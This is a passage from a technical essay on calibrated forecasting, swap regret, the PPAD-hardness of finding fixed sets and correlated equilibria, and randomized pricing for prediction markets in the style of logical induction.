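The method takes poly(d) · log t steps in round t. The logarithm appears because the merged order grows with the number of past errors and the forecaster needs slightly more precision to keep the profit within the tolerance. This rate applies when the tests combine a fixed number of features, so that the forecaster can keep running totals. With infinitely many features, every evaluation of the merged order has to go through the past days. Ignoring factors that depend on d, Farina and Perdomo's bounds on the total time to reach an average error of 0.01 are:

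| Method | Fixed number of features | Any number of features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ellipsoid | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| Small steps | 10^12 | 10^24 |

The small-step method falls so far behind because it needs about t² steps on day t.

In this framework, the forecaster also outputs a distribution from which anyone can draw artificial outcomes. The forecaster passes a test if the test's average is about the same on real and artificial outcomes. In one example, the forecaster predicts daily rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check whether the average for each state is right given the day's atmospheric data, and whether pairs of states get rain together as often as predicted. The forecaster needs only 51 possible rain maps per day.

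The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. If the atmospheric data and a test's weights both have length 1, the average error is at most 4√(3/T), which is about 0.07 after 10,000 days, or 27 years. Farina and Perdomo scale the rainfall so that the squares of the 50 states' amounts add up to at most 1. If every state gets the same amount, each gets at most 0.14, so the error bound after 27 years is still about half that amount.

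### Why strict calibration takes longer

Ordinary calibration is much more demanding than these tests, because errors at different forecasts never cancel. According to Fishelson and Mohri, it is the same as passing every bounded test, including tests that treat each forecast separately. Farina and Perdomo's forecaster reaches an average error of ε after about 1/ε² days. They report that any method needs d^poly(1/ε) days for strict calibration with many outcomes.

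The known methods for strict calibration come from *swap regret*. In Fishelson and Mohri's example, an event planner earns $100 from a picnic if it stays dry and loses $900 if it rains, so the planner should hold the picnic when the chance of rain is below 10%. Ordinary regret compares the planner's earnings with those from always holding the picnic or always cancelling. Swap regret compares them with the earnings from rules such as cancelling on exactly the days when the planner held the picnic. A planner who follows calibrated forecasts has low swap regret, because it rained on fewer than about 10% of the days with picnics.

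A forecaster can also get calibration from low swap regret, by treating forecasts as actions and squared errors as losses. If it rains on 36 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30%, saying 36% on those days would have reduced the total squared error by 100 × 0.06² = 0.36. Low swap regret means that such changes could have reduced the total error only slightly. But older methods needed a number of days proportional to the number of possible forecasts, which is exponential in d. For algorithms from 2024, the number of days depends on the number of possible forecasts only through its logarithm, but it grows exponentially with 1/ε.

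Peng's forecaster uses this approach. Each of its rules divides the T days into blocks and forecasts the frequency of each outcome so far in the current block, and each rule's blocks are much shorter than those of the rule before. If a rule does badly, the frequencies must vary a lot within its blocks, so the next rule's shorter blocks are more predictable. Peng measures predictability with entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and log d when all d outcomes are equally common. As the blocks get shorter, the average entropy can fall by at most log d in total. With L rules, it therefore falls by at most log(d)/L per rule on average, which limits the calibration error to about √(log(d)/L).

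The number of days is exponential in the number of rules. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) extends the method to forecasts in any convex set. The extended method uses H^L days, with H = 4/ε and L = 12/ε if the set has diameter 1 and losses lie between 0 and 1. For an average squared error of ε = 0.1, this is 40^120, or about 10^192 days. Fishelson and Mohri's harmonic weights reduce the exponent. With them, the method uses e^O(1/ε) days in any dimension when the forecasts lie in a ball of radius 1 and errors are measured by ordinary distance.

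### Fixed sets

Swap regret is also connected to correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator draws a strategy for each player at random from a joint distribution and tells each player only their own. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by using a rule that replaces the recommended strategy with another. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues called it a major open question whether such a distribution is hard to find to fine accuracy when players have continuous strategies, such as lists of numbers. Anagnostides and colleagues settled the question in October 2026 by studying a generalisation of fixed points.

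A *fixed set* of a function f is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the images f(x) of points x in the set. A fixed point is a fixed set with one member. A cycle is also a fixed set, since each of its points is the image of the one before. For example, the four lists of prices in the table above form a cycle of the rotation (a, b) → (1 − b, a).

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that fixed sets are PPAD-hard to find for functions that map lists of d numbers to lists of d numbers. For every C, there is a c such that it is PPAD-hard to find a fixed set with at most d^C points and an error of at most d^−c.

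The proof turns a fixed set back into a fixed point. Its main tool is a slowed-down version of f,

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x)

which moves each point only a fraction α of the way to f(x) and has the same fixed points. Suppose k points form a cycle of f_α. Each step covers a distance of at most α, so the whole cycle is at most kα wide. If α is much smaller than 1/k, the displacement f(x) − x is nearly the same at all k points. The displacements add up to zero because the cycle closes, so each of them must be close to zero. Every point on the cycle is therefore an approximate fixed point of f.

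In a general fixed set, a point may be an average of images that lie far apart, so the set can be wide even when α is small. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore apply several slowed versions of f at once, each to its own copy of the cube. A fixed set of the combined function gives a fixed set in each copy, and all of these sets have the same weights.

The weights define a random walk on the members of the set. In the copy with slowness α, the walk can't spread far in much fewer than 1/α steps. Over much more than 1/α steps, the displacements along the walk must average to nearly zero, or the points would leave the cube. The proof relies on a copy in which the entropy of the walk's position, which measures how uncertain it is, barely increases between these two times. Entropy never decreases as the walk goes on, and with k points it can't exceed log k. If the time ranges of the copies follow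 one after another, the increase must therefore be small in at least one copy. In that copy, the walk stays among points that are close together and whose displacements average to nearly zero, so at least one of them is an approximate fixed point of f.

This resembles the way Peng's proof divides a limited amount of entropy among the rules. The idea of using several scales came from GPT-6 Astra after the researchers had spent most of a year on fixed sets.

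The reduction from fixed sets to games uses two players who each choose a list of d numbers. Player 1 picks x and loses the squared distance from x to y. Player 2 picks y and loses the squared distance from y to f(x). In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x must be the average of the y's that the mediator draws with it, and each y must be the average of the corresponding f(x). The recommended x's therefore form a fixed set, so computing an approximate correlated equilibrium of this game is PPAD-hard under the same limits on size and error. Without any complexity assumption, a randomised algorithm that can only query the payoffs needs 2^Ω(d/log d) queries in the worst case to succeed with probability 2/3.

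Fixed sets are easy to find at rough accuracy. We can start at any point and apply f repeatedly until we have N points. Each point after the first is the image of the one before, so only one of the N points contributes an error, and the average error is at most about 1/N. For a hundred points, that is about 0.01. The problem becomes hard only when the required error is much smaller than one over the number of points allowed. The proof requires extreme accuracy. For example, if f at most doubles distances, we allow 1,000 points, and we want a point that f moves by at most 0.1, the proof uses over a million copies and an error of about 10^−10,000,000.

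The expected inequality does not have this difficulty at fine accuracy. The corresponding relaxation of a fixed point requires only that the average of f(x) over the distribution equal the average of x, whereas a fixed set must account for each of its points separately.

### What the outcomes may depend on

In the general form of the expected variational inequality, Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed world w with a function φ(p) from a chosen family, which is how they cover swap regret. For a market, we can interpret φ(p) as the probabilities of the events when the market maker draws the prices p. The choice of family then determines how the outcomes may react to the draw:

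| The events' probabilities may depend on | Finding the random prices |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in the draw | Polynomial time |
| The drawn prices, through any linear function | Polynomial time |
| For each of two groups of events, the prices drawn for that group | PPAD-hard at fine accuracy |
| The drawn prices, in any way | PPAD-hard even at rough accuracy |

The third row restates the result on correlated equilibria. Let x and y be the price lists for two groups of d events, and suppose the trader orders y − x shares in the x group and f(x) − y shares in the y group. Suppose also that, for each x, the events in the x group happen with probabilities equal to the average of the y's drawn with that x. The trader's expected profit in this group is then the average squared distance between x and that average. If this profit is small, x is close to the average of the y's drawn with it. By the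 same argument for the other group, y is close to an average of the f(x), so the x's form an approximate fixed set.

In the last row, random drawing no longer helps. The outcomes can always be those that profit the trader most at the drawn prices, so the trader's expected profit is the average of its best-case profits. If that average is small, at least one price list in the draw must be nearly unexploitable by itself.

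### Leaked forecasts

In their 2018 paper on leaky forecasts, Foster and Hart let an agent decide the outcome after seeing the day's forecast. Smooth calibration is still possible in that situation, but no forecaster can guarantee ordinary calibration, even with random forecasts, because the agent can follow the rule in Dawid's example and make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

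A sentence about the market's own current price behaves like this agent. Suppose the sentence is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents, and the market maker posts 49 or 51 cents with equal probability. The jumping trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51. If the draw didn't affect whether the sentence was true, the trader would make one cent on average, whether it was true or false. But the sentence is true at 49 cents and false at 51, so the trader makes 51 cents every time.

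The market maker can safely price a sentence about the probabilities it uses for the draw, such as "the market maker is more likely to post a price below 50 cents than above it". These probabilities are fixed before the draw, and the bound on expected profit holds in every world. Fishelson and Mohri's guarantee likewise holds even if an adversary sees the whole distribution before choosing the outcome.

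Most sentences in logical induction, such as those about digits of π, don't depend on the draw either. Random prices could replace the brute-force search for these sentences, although none of the papers proposes this. With the same daily tolerances as before, the merged trader's expected total gain in any one world is at most $1, and it can't lose more than $2 if that world stays plausible. The chance that it is ever ahead by X dollars is then at most 3/(X + 2), or 1% for $298. The number of times the market maker must run the merged trader each day would grow only polynomially with the number of sentences, but the market maker would still have to work out each trader's worst plausible world, which can be NP-hard.

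For sentences that do mention today's price, the market maker could draw only from prices that are very close together. A leak would then reveal little, and outcomes that change gradually with the price would be almost the same for every draw. This is easy for one event, because the market maker can choose randomly between two neighbouring prices on a grid. For several events, Foster and Hart prove that such a distribution always exists, using at most d + 1 nearby lists of prices, but their proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The fixed-point problem is unavoidable if the trader's order changes little over the distance between the lists, because any one of them is then nearly unexploitable by itself, and finding the distribution is as hard as finding one such list.
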